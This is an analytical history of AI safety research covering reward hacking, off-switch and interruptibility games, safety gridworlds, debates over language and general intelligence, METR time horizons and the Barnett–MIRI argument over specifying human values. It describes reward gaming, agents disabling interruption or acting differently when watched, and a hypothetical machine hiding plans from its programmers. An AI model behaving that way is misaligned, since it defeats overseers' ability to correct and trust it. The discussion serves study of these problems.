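Safety researchers at the laboratories mostly studied the kind of system their colleagues were building. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss accidents without relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

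- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every stray object, but should still throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
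- **Distributional shift:** it learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

The paper also discusses solutions, most of which have problems of their own. To prevent side effects, designers could penalise the robot for any change in the room since it started, but then it would try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Or they could penalise it for having influence, using a standard measure of how many outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because it can press the button or not.

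Amodei and colleagues said they chose an agent because reinforcement learning was increasingly promising, agents and their environments were getting more complex, and AI systems were becoming more autonomous. They thought systems that only made recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically had relatively little potential to cause harm. This is fairly good evidence that they worried less about machines that only produce words. They also said that other kinds of AI were possible and would probably have similar problems.

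That expectation has held up reasonably well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the robot to explain side effects and reward gaming. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program does much the same thing as a robot that hides a mess. The mop example is less useful, because a system trained on a lot of human writing already has plenty of information about water and electricity.

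### Agents with an off switch

Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it. In 2016 two groups of researchers expressed this concern as problems small enough to solve mathematically.

Laurent Orseau, by then at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build a learner that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. They found that the answer depends partly on the learning rule. Suppose a robot mower gets a reward of 7 for mowing the near lawn and 10 for the far lawn, which it reaches through a gate. Half the time someone stops it at the gate and steers it back to the shed, where it gets 0. Sarsa, a common method, learns from whatever the mower does next, including what people make it do. It values going to the gate at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the mower learns to avoid interruption by staying on the near lawn. Another method, Q-learning, values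 a step by the best action available afterwards. It values going to the gate at 10, so the mower keeps going there however often someone steers it back.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley took a different approach in "The Off-Switch Game". Their robot is uncertain whether its plan is good for its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. If U is the plan's value to the owner, and the owner always chooses correctly, the values of these options are:

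Act: E[U]

Switch off: 0

Wait for the owner: E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the plan being worth 10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

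Owners also make mistakes. If this owner chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still better than acting. If the error rate is above 40%, the robot does better by ignoring its owner. This protection is therefore weakest where the robot understands its plans much better than its owner does. The argument also doesn't depend on a reward signal or a simulated world, and has more in common with Dewey's value learner than with DeepMind's game players.

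### A boat race and eight small grids

Researchers soon had a real example of reward hacking. OpenAI used Universe to train an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Clark and Amodei, the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

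The agent earned its points within the game's rules, without tampering with the score as a wireheading machine would, and it needed no understanding of the race. The case therefore supports the warning that designers will choose poor measures of what they want, but it doesn't show that a clever agent will seize control of its reward. DeepMind (2020) described the points as a "shaping" reward, which is given for steps along the way and can change which strategy is best. Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations or feedback, and OpenAI and DeepMind tested feedback in their 2017 paper on human preferences.

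In November 2017 a DeepMind team that included Legg, Orseau and Everitt published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of very simple test worlds. Each put an agent on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, where it could move up, down, left or right. The agent usually lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a goal. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured whether it had behaved as they really wanted.

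In the off-switch world, the agent must cross a square that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour 10. The direct route earns 44 points half the time and −100 the other half, or −28 on average, while the detour always earns 40. A reward maximiser therefore presses the button. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, 44 to 40.

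In another world, the agent is penalised for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. Leike and colleagues compared this with the diesel cars that had recently behaved differently during emissions tests. In a third world, the agent can push a box into a corner but can't get the box out again.

AI Safety Gridworlds tested two recent reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both became good at earning the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this, since neither agent could know about that score, and admitted that the test could seem unfair. The result is therefore weak evidence of how likely such failures are. The worlds were more useful as a minimal check, because a method that fails on a tiny grid is unlikely to be safe in a factory.

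Leike and colleagues chose the problems with AGI in mind, but they left out three that they considered important and found harder to turn into grids. These were interpretability (understanding what happens inside a network), overseeing work that is hard to judge, and learning a reward from people. All three became major topics in research on language models.

### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI was also working on text, though on a much smaller scale. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The reviews came to 38 billion bytes, about 380 times the text in Hutter's original compression prize. The network was recurrent, meaning it read one character at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 numbers, or units. Training took a month on four graphics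 processors.

The researchers then tested whether these 4,096 numbers were useful for something else by fitting a simple classifier that used them to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. It could match some older systems with only about a dozen labelled examples.

One unit contained nearly all the information about whether a reviewer was pleased. On a collection of longer film reviews, this unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. The network wrote happy reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, and mostly complaints when they fixed it at a negative one.

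The network learned to detect sentiment without being given labels for it. Knowing a reviewer's mood helps predict the next letters. After "I sent it back because the handle", "broke" is much more likely than "shines". This is a small practical case of Mahoney's argument that a program has to learn about more than letters to predict text well. OpenAI's team wrote in their announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), that they were "very surprised". They thought the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next, and suggested trying a broader range of text.

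The method did much worse on text other than product reviews. On 598,000 reviews of businesses, it did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on common short phrases. Given two descriptions of pictures, such as one of a sea turtle hunting for fish, it did badly at judging how similar they were in meaning. The researchers presented prediction as a way to get internal summaries useful for other tasks, not as a route to general intelligence. A reader in 2017 would have had to extrapolate a long way to see the method as a rival to AlphaGo.

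The three researchers had also worked on games. Four months earlier, OpenAI had credited Radford with helping to add environments to Universe, and Jozefowicz and Sutskever with work on its first agents. At that point the same people could reasonably try both approaches.

### How people judge the games programme now

Andrej Karpathy, who wrote about imitation Shakespeare in 2015 and then worked at OpenAI, now thinks the emphasis on games was "a misstep". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that for several years everyone, including the early OpenAI, was doing reinforcement learning on games. He remembers always being suspicious of this, because he wanted something that could do an accountant's work and couldn't see how games would lead to it. His own project within Universe was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages. The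 2016 credits list him under web tasks, which fits his account but doesn't show what he thought about games at the time.

Karpathy also thinks his own project came far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random finds so few rewards that it uses enormous amounts of computing power and learns almost nothing. Developers still train agents to use computers, but they now start with a language model, which has already learned a lot about what is on the screen. So he thinks the laboratories were right to want agents but should have built language models first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly agrees in his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, but adds that focused effort on Atari and Universe achieved a lot before it stalled.

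Patel presented the opposing view of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Animals make sense of the world from what they perceive, without language or labels, so perhaps AI should too. Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned this from rewards. Evolution built in much of what it needs, and he sees training on Internet text as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel objected that evolution mainly gives animals a way of learning, rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, and said that predicting text gives a network both.

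In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, argued with Sutton and two colleagues that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence, including language. Silver and Sutton argued again for learning from experience in 2025. AlphaZero is still some of their best evidence, since it learned without seeing any human games and overtook a program that had learned from human experts. But it could play itself millions of times under exact rules, with a clear result after each game, and very few other kinds of work offer that.

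## Does fluent language require general intelligence?

Many early writers on AI expected language to be one of the last things a machine mastered. They thought a machine fluent in human language would already be generally intelligent, or very nearly. This belief is probably the best single explanation for the neglect of text predictors, because it gave writers no reason to prepare for a machine that was fluent but still limited.

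### "AI-complete" problems

The belief that fluent language requires general intelligence is older than computers. In 1637 Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but that it could never reply sensibly to everything people said to it, as any human can. The article *Turing test* quotes this passage and treats it as a forerunner of Turing's idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss. He instead proposed a conversation test in which a judge can bring up any subject, including arithmetic and poetry.

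By the late 1980s AI researchers had a name for problems that seemed to require the whole of intelligence. Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist, coined the term "AI-complete" on the model of "NP-complete", which describes certain problems in the mathematics of computing. A fast method for solving any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, because there is a way to turn each into any other. Mathematicians call this a reduction. For example, someone whose calculator can square, add, subtract and halve numbers, but not multiply them, can use this formula:

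a × b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

Multiplication reduces to squaring, so anyone who can square can also multiply. For example, 7 × 5 = (12² − 7² − 5²) / 2 = (144 − 49 − 25) / 2 = 35.

Understanding language looked AI-complete because even simple sentences depend on knowledge of the world. In "Anna gave the ladder back to Maria because she needed it", "she" is probably Maria. If the sentence ends "because she had finished with it", "she" is Anna. Readers work this out from what they know about borrowing. People write about nearly everything, so a machine that never misread a sentence would apparently need equally broad knowledge.

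Turing's test comes closer to providing a real reduction. A judge can type in any problem that can be put into words, so a machine that always answers as well as a person can solve any such problem as well as a person. Yampolskiy claimed to prove this way, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), that the Turing test is AI-complete. The reduction works only if the judge may ask for anything and wait as long as the answer takes. A judge with only five minutes, for example, can't find out whether the machine could write a good history of Portugal.

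Some readers of *Superintelligence* doubted the idea of AI-completeness when the LessWrong group discussed it in September 2014. One called it a seductive notion and complained that nobody had explained how to use a machine with perfect command of language to build one that proved theorems. He suspected that people were reasoning from "language is very hard" and "AI is very hard" to "they must be the same problem". He also said that the term combined two separate claims, that engineers might be unable to solve a problem before they had AGI and that solving it might help them build AGI. He expected the first to be true of perfect machine translation but doubted the second. A perfect translator could turn a request for a proof into French without knowing how to prove the theorem.

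Another participant thought that programs might one day translate as well as native speakers by finding patterns in an enormous amount of text, without understanding any of it. A third accepted that true understanding of language was AI-complete, but only in a rather trivial sense. He said that a machine needs most of a competent human's other abilities to match a competent speaker. This makes the claim hard to refute but much less useful to a forecaster, because it leaves open how well a machine might use language before it had those other abilities.

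### Bostrom's "short step"

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions the view that language is AI-complete. This would mean, he writes, that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either already have one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step from such a general capability".

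Bostrom introduces the idea as a common opinion and hedges the conclusion, but he doesn't argue against it. The idea also fits what he says elsewhere in the chapter about early AI. In the 1970s a program called SHRDLU could follow typed English instructions and answer questions about a simulated world of coloured blocks. Bostrom notes that programmers often couldn't extend such successes to harder or more varied problems. After decades of such difficulties, it was reasonable to think that fluent language would require something close to general intelligence.

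The same chapter contains a warning against the argument. In the late 1950s several experts thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Bostrom lists abilities that people might have expected it to need, such as learning abstract concepts and modelling an opponent's thinking. A special-purpose algorithm and fast processors turned out to be enough. Bostrom speculates that general reasoning, or some key ability in programming, might also have a surprisingly simple solution. He doesn't consider that a simple method might produce fluent language in a system that lacks much of general intelligence.

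He also quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do most things that require thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Notes for the *Superintelligence reading group* asked whether machines that mastered vision and common sense could then easily start a company or do research. One reader doubted it, because mathematics and programming need no eyes or limbs and AI hadn't taken over either. He concluded that the thinking itself must still be hard. Another reader thought that writing code was the easier part of programming, and that deciding what a program should do would usually take human-like ability.

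Some AI-risk writers did not expect progress with language to mean that AGI was close. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from around 2016, uses hypothetical dates to illustrate a "moderate takeoff". AI gets better at translation and driving between 2020 and 2050, is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, and is far more intelligent than Einstein a year later. The scenario treats translation as one of several specific problems, which AI can get better at for decades without becoming generally intelligent.

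### If language comes last

Safety depends partly on whether machines learn to understand language before they become powerful. Suppose programmers want a machine to run a care home and keep the residents comfortable. If it can understand language years before it becomes powerful, the programmers can write their instructions in English, ask what it would do about a resident who refuses her medicine, test it on many other cases, and correct the instructions. If it understands language only once it is already powerful, the programmers must specify "comfortable" in some other way while it is still weak. By the time it learns what they meant, it may have a goal of its own and, as Bostrom feared, resist any change to that goal.

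MIRI's writers described this predicament before language models worked well. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe the values of a friendly AI, and that tests can't guarantee someone has conveyed those values. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later ran MIRI's research communications, responded to the suggestion that programmers simply tell a young AI to work out what they mean by saying that the AI might not yet be able to understand that instruction either.

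Ten years later Matthew Barnett, a researcher of AI trends, suspected that MIRI had found it so hard to specify a machine's objectives because its staff expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late for that understanding to help. Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans in science generally, and wrote that this changed some of their views about AI. But he denied that MIRI's argument had ever depended on machines being bad at language. This disagreement is part of a longer dispute about whether specifying human values was the hard part.

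Bensinger's admission was mildly embarrassing, so it is good evidence of the order he and Yudkowsky expected. It doesn't confirm Barnett's guess that this expectation made the problem of objectives look harder to them. Yudkowsky also said in 2023 that GPT-4 had in some ways gone a bit further than he had expected this kind of system to go.

In a LessWrong discussion from around 2010, a sceptic could imagine a machine that understood an English sentence but couldn't imagine one that controlled the Earth's future. Someone replied that the second was only modestly harder than the first, just as Einstein was only modestly cleverer than George W. Bush. Yudkowsky said this was well put and that he would try to remember it.

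A third person objected that people would once have said the same about playing good chess. The reply was that "understanding" implies a much deeper model than "playing". A fair comparison would be with a program that could learn any board game to expert level without anyone coding in the rules. DeepMind's MuZero came close in 2019, when it learned chess, shogi and Go without a built-in model of how each game worked. Neither chess programs nor MuZero led to control of the Earth, so the sceptic's comparison looks better than it did in 2010.

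### Fluent in 2023

GPT-4 could answer questions, summarise documents, change the tone of a letter and explain a joke. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with either a human or a program and then decide which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Turing had predicted in 1950 that machines would be able to fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes.

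Longer pieces of work were another matter. METR, an organisation in California that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a system is as likely to fail as to succeed. Researchers first time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. They then give the same tasks to an AI system that can run commands on a computer, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

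P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, and METR calls h the system's 50% time horizon. Because h is measured in human time, the system itself may finish much sooner or later.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. With β set at 1 for illustration, GPT-4 would succeed at 78% of one-minute tasks, 20% of 14-minute tasks and about 6% of tasks that take a person an hour. Later systems, also built on language models, did far better.

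| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

The last figure is about 91 times the first. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would still leave Claude Opus 4.5 at about 73 times GPT-4's level. On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

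The table is good evidence that GPT-4 was far less capable at sustained technical work than at conversation, and that its successors closed much of that gap. It is weaker evidence about whether any of them is generally intelligent. The 3.5-minute figure doesn't describe everything GPT-4 could do, since it could write in seconds an essay that would take most people an hour. METR's tasks also have clear results that software can usually check, unlike much of an ordinary job. A system that can finish a 12-hour programming task half the time may still be bad at running a small office for two days.

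### How short is a short step?

Erik Mueller stated the strongest version of the belief in his 1987 dissertation, where he wrote that anyone who solved one AI problem could solve all the others. If conversation is one such problem, GPT-4 is a fairly clear counterexample, because its builders solved conversation but couldn't rely on the model to complete an afternoon's programming work.

Someone who still thinks language is AI-complete can reply that GPT-4 didn't understand language as well as an adult does. An adult reading a 400-page case file can notice that a witness on page 310 contradicts a letter on page 12, and GPT-4 was unreliable at this. On this view, GPT-4 had mastered the easy part of language, and the hard part had to wait for other abilities. A machine would disprove this if it could read and discuss book-length documents as well as a lawyer but repeatedly failed at equally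 long work of other kinds, such as planning a building project. Judging by the horizons, the abilities seem to have grown together so far, but the horizons don't measure reading separately.

Even if full language understanding turns out to be AI-complete, the writers who expected useful language ability to come too late to help with safety were wrong about the timing. The people in charge of the care home need a machine that can follow ordinary instructions and answer questions about them while it is still too weak to do much harm. It doesn't have to understand every sentence as well as a lawyer. GPT-4 was roughly that machine, although whether it would keep doing what people meant as it became more powerful is a separate question.

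Bostrom's claim about a short step is harder to judge because he didn't say how short. To someone who expected a seed AI to improve itself within weeks, the three and a half years since GPT-4's release would be a long time. But the person who coined Yudkowsky's favourite phrase compared the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth with the few decades computers took to get from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters. A reader of Barnett's essay pointed out in 2023 that, by that standard, the prediction could still come true.

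Programmers spent more than twenty years improving on Deep Blue, and the resulting programs still only play chess, whereas improving language models produced systems that also write software, work through mathematics and use a computer. Fluency in language was therefore much closer to general ability than skill at chess was, which is roughly what people meant when they called language AI-complete. According to the notes for the *Superintelligence reading group*, if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first human-level machine will be far better than people at many of them. Some abilities therefore have to reach human level before others, and language was one of the early ones.

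But fluency may not have caused what followed. Between 2023 and 2026 developers also spent far more on computing, trained models by reinforcement learning on long problems, and gave them tools. Perhaps these changes would have worked almost as well on a system that started with less language. The best test would be to give the same later training to two systems, only one of which started as a fluent language model. OpenAI's early web agents are a crude version of the system without that start. They rarely found any reward, which suggests that language made a large difference, though they also had far less computing power.

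Future events could also decide between the two readings. If systems built on language models stop improving for ten or fifteen years while still unable to do most intellectual work, or if an unrelated design learns to do that work first, then fluency was far from general intelligence and Bostrom's passage was wrong. If a descendant of GPT-4 can do most such work by about 2030, "short step" will seem a fair description, though the gap was probably longer than he imagined. The evidence up to late 2026 favours the second reading, but people still disagree about whether the newest systems are generally intelligent, and the tests they use cover only some kinds of work.

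### Fluency without understanding

Some people deny that language models understand anything. If they are right, GPT-4 isn't evidence that understanding came before general intelligence. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and has nothing useful to offer.

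When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it produced nonsense. Later models give sensible advice, but this isn't an entirely fair test of the argument. The octopus had read only two people's chat, whereas a language model has read a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence, and many recent models have also learned from pictures. A better test would invent thousands of unfamiliar objects, describe them in words, and ask both people and a text-only model what would happen if someone bent, dropped or stacked them. If the model did as well as the people, it would be hard to argue that text alone can't teach a machine to reason about things it has never seen. A much worse result would mean that Bender and Koller had found a real limit.

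In 1980, the philosopher John Searle raised a different objection. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using an enormous rulebook to match incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones. People outside think they are talking to a fluent speaker, though the person inside understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Defenders of AI usually reply that the whole system might understand even if the person doesn't.

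Searle allows the room's answers to be perfect, so no experiment on them could settle whether the room understands Chinese. His argument therefore has little bearing on Bostrom's claim, which is about what a machine can do. If the answers were perfect, people could pass in an unsolved mathematics problem, or a request for a plan to take over a bank, and get back an answer that worked.

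## Was specifying human values the hard part?

In 2023, people could ask GPT-4 whether a plan was cruel or reckless and usually get a sensible answer. MIRI's writers had spent years explaining how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. In October of that year, Matthew Barnett argued that they should now consider the problem easier than they had said. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied that he had misunderstood them. Much of the disagreement is about what two old stories were meant to show.

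### The mother and the broom

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine inside that may reset time after each outcome. Its owner chooses how likely a reset is for each possible outcome. If the owner sets the chance of a reset at 99% after heads and 1% after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

The owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures where she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He also cares about burns, trauma and the family dog, and he can't list every such concern in advance. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish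 is safe unless it includes a person's entire morality, which is finite but very long.

One reader objected that ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions. Suppose a neighbour has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and the gas main has a 1 in a million chance of exploding. If the pump resets 99% of rescues and no explosions, a rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. If it resets all but one in ten million rescues, an explosion becomes 100 times as likely as a rescue. So a badly worded wish may do little harm when the machine granting it is weak. Taylor's quantilizer relies on the same fact.

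In a talk at Google, which MIRI published in April 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. He imagined Mickey writing a program that looks for actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one 0. Mickey's real values would also include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and 0.2 if the result is funny.

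The broom has a reason to keep pouring even when it is almost sure that it has succeeded, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does to keep recounting its paperclips. It will pour another bucket to become slightly surer, even if that floods the workshop and lowers Mickey's score by about 10.

Mickey would also like a button that stops the broom, without giving the broom a reason to press the button itself or to keep him from pressing it. Soares described one attempt that adjusts the score for stopping until it matches the score for carrying on. If the best plan for filling the cauldron has an expected score of 0.95 and the best plan for stopping scores 1, Mickey subtracts 0.05 from stopping. The broom then gains nothing by interfering with the button. But it also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to reject an update that deletes the button's code. Soares and his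 colleagues hadn't found a scoring function that avoided all these faults.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett separated a machine that understands human values from a usable statement of those values, and both from a machine that cares about them. A customs officer may understand exactly which parcels look suspicious but keep it to himself. If he writes a checklist that any clerk can apply, his employers have something they can use. Neither his understanding nor the checklist makes him want to stop smuggling. Barnett's argument was about the checklist:

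1. A machine can fail its users because their instructions don't capture what they want, or because it doesn't pursue those instructions even when they do.
2. MIRI's writers said that both problems would be hard.
3. To solve the problem with instructions, people need a function they can consult that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. A machine that merely understands human values isn't enough, because it might lie or stay silent.
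4. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. It answers moral questions sensibly, and it generally does what users mean, even when they word a request badly.
5. So stating human values was easier than MIRI's writers had suggested, and they should be somewhat more optimistic about making AI safe.

Barnett said repeatedly that he wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values either. He thought models in the next few years would correct most of GPT-4's remaining mistakes of judgement, and he offered to bet on it.

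### What MIRI's writers replied

Yudkowsky said he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would give a thumbs-up to. He thought the length of a full description of human values matters because the whole description has to get into the machine's *preferences*. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't solve the main problem. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of his old essay, protesting that people were misrepresenting it and saying that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

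Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting GPT-4, since a machine could already consult a human. One answer is that a planner considering a thousand steps a second can't ask a person about each one, and the person wouldn't know enough about the situation. A language model can read the whole plan and comment on every step, which makes it much more useful than a human adviser for checking a machine's work, though the machine may not follow the advice.

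Soares said the hard part was finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful machine optimises for them as hard as it can. He had never thought it was getting a machine to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He put choosing what to aim for at under 20% of the problem, and considered it much harder to aim a machine at anything at all. If GPT-4 had done half the work of choosing, at least 90% of the problem would remain by his estimate. Soares and Barnett could therefore agree about what GPT-4 can do and still draw very different conclusions.

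Barnett thought a usable function would also make the rest of the problem easier, because "do what this model rates as good" is far shorter than a full description of human values, and a shorter goal might be easier to get into a machine. Another participant answered that a good model of the world shortens the description of every goal. Suppose it takes 300 bits to describe what people want and 290 to describe an unwanted goal that would score equally well in training. If training favours simpler goals as Solomonoff's predictor favours shorter programs, the unwanted goal is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If a better model of the world cuts the descriptions to 20 and 10 bits, the unwanted goal is still 1,024 times as likely.

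That argument depends on how large the gap is and whether training works like this, and nobody had measured either. It does show that human values have to become easier to state *relative to* the alternatives, not just easy to state.

### What they had written before

All three writers were defending their own record, so the old passages are better evidence than their memories. In 2023 Soares quoted the abstract from a later version of his value learning paper, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In the abstract that MIRI published in 2015, he warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is much closer to Barnett's reading. But he had already written in the introduction to the first version that understanding people's intentions doesn't make a machine act on them. The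 later abstract made this point more prominent, years before GPT-4.

The 2017 talk contains even better evidence for MIRI. In a footnote, Soares considered whether people could give a very intelligent machine vague instructions in English, since it would understand them. He replied that this confuses the machine's model of the world with its objective. The machine may learn a great deal about human language and concepts and use that knowledge to pursue whatever objective it already has.

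He also explained why he expected the objective to be harder to get right. A machine with false beliefs does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to correct them, but it can do extremely well by those standards with the wrong objective, which leaves it no such reason to change the objective. One critic pointed out in 2023 that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise false predictions. That is true, but a machine that behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to serve some other aim would escape the penalty.

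Yudkowsky told a similar story in an earlier talk, which has an abridged transcript in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Programmers build a machine to produce smiles, and it asks them in plain English whether it may inject people with heroin. They refuse and add a penalty for giving people drugs. The machine becomes intelligent enough to work out that they would also object to its next idea, altering brains to produce their own opiates, so it hides the plan. Its understanding of what the programmers want helps it deceive them. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) makes the same point using Hume's law, the principle that facts alone can't tell anyone what they ought to do.

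Other passages support Barnett. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work lay mostly both in designing a good way for machines to learn values and in making sure the part that chooses actions was properly connected to the result. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein gave "value specification" its own main heading but only about two pages, compared with about five for highly reliable agents. That roughly fits Bensinger's recollection that MIRI considered value specification a smallish but real part of the problem.

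On Arbital, Yudkowsky called it "still difficult" to convey even a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing patients or causing other harm. This is evidence that MIRI worried about conveying goals to machines, and not only about making machines care about them. GPT-4 could explain in some detail why a cure mustn't kill the patient, without anyone having to write a definition of harm for it.

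A 2012 retelling of the story of the mother, *value is complex and fragile*, also invites the reading Yudkowsky rejects. It introduces the story by saying that a mind which didn't evolve alongside ours "wouldn't know what not to do" and might bake a cake with squid, gamma rays or Toyotas. The retelling is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's own view in 2007, but it gave readers some reason to think the story was about a machine without common sense.

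Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" supports MIRI less than its title suggests. Barnett noticed that it mostly describes a machine that pursues its goal exactly as written and ignores what the programmers meant. Bensinger largely agreed, and added that some of the essay now looked false or confusing to him, especially the idea that programmers could give an AGI a utility function they had written themselves.

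So Barnett was right that MIRI's writers treated stating human values as a difficult problem in its own right. MIRI's writers were right that they had always distinguished it from making a machine care about those values, which they considered harder. People who say that MIRI expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human morality are wrong, as Barnett himself said.

### How good a function is GPT-4?

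It is less clear that GPT-4 provides what MIRI wanted. An Arbital page described the ideal as a function that takes a complete *physical* description of the universe and returns the universe's value. According to the page, as of 2017 no one had made a formal proposal for learning such a function that critics hadn't immediately shot down. GPT-4 judges written descriptions, which can leave out important facts. If a hospital's planning program reports that "the patient no longer complains of pain" but omits that the patient has died, GPT-4 may approve. It can ask the program further questions, but its judgment still depends on the answers.

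A judge can also be reliable enough to give advice but not reliable enough for its ratings to serve as a machine's goal. Suppose GPT-4 mistakes one terrible plan in 10,000 for an excellent one. Someone who asks it about ten terrible plans has about a 0.1% chance of being misled. But if a machine searches through a million terrible plans for whatever GPT-4 rates highest, it will find about 100 that fool GPT-4. This is the difficulty Soares meant, and it also arises with human judges. Developers can reduce it by limiting the search or using several judges with different weaknesses.

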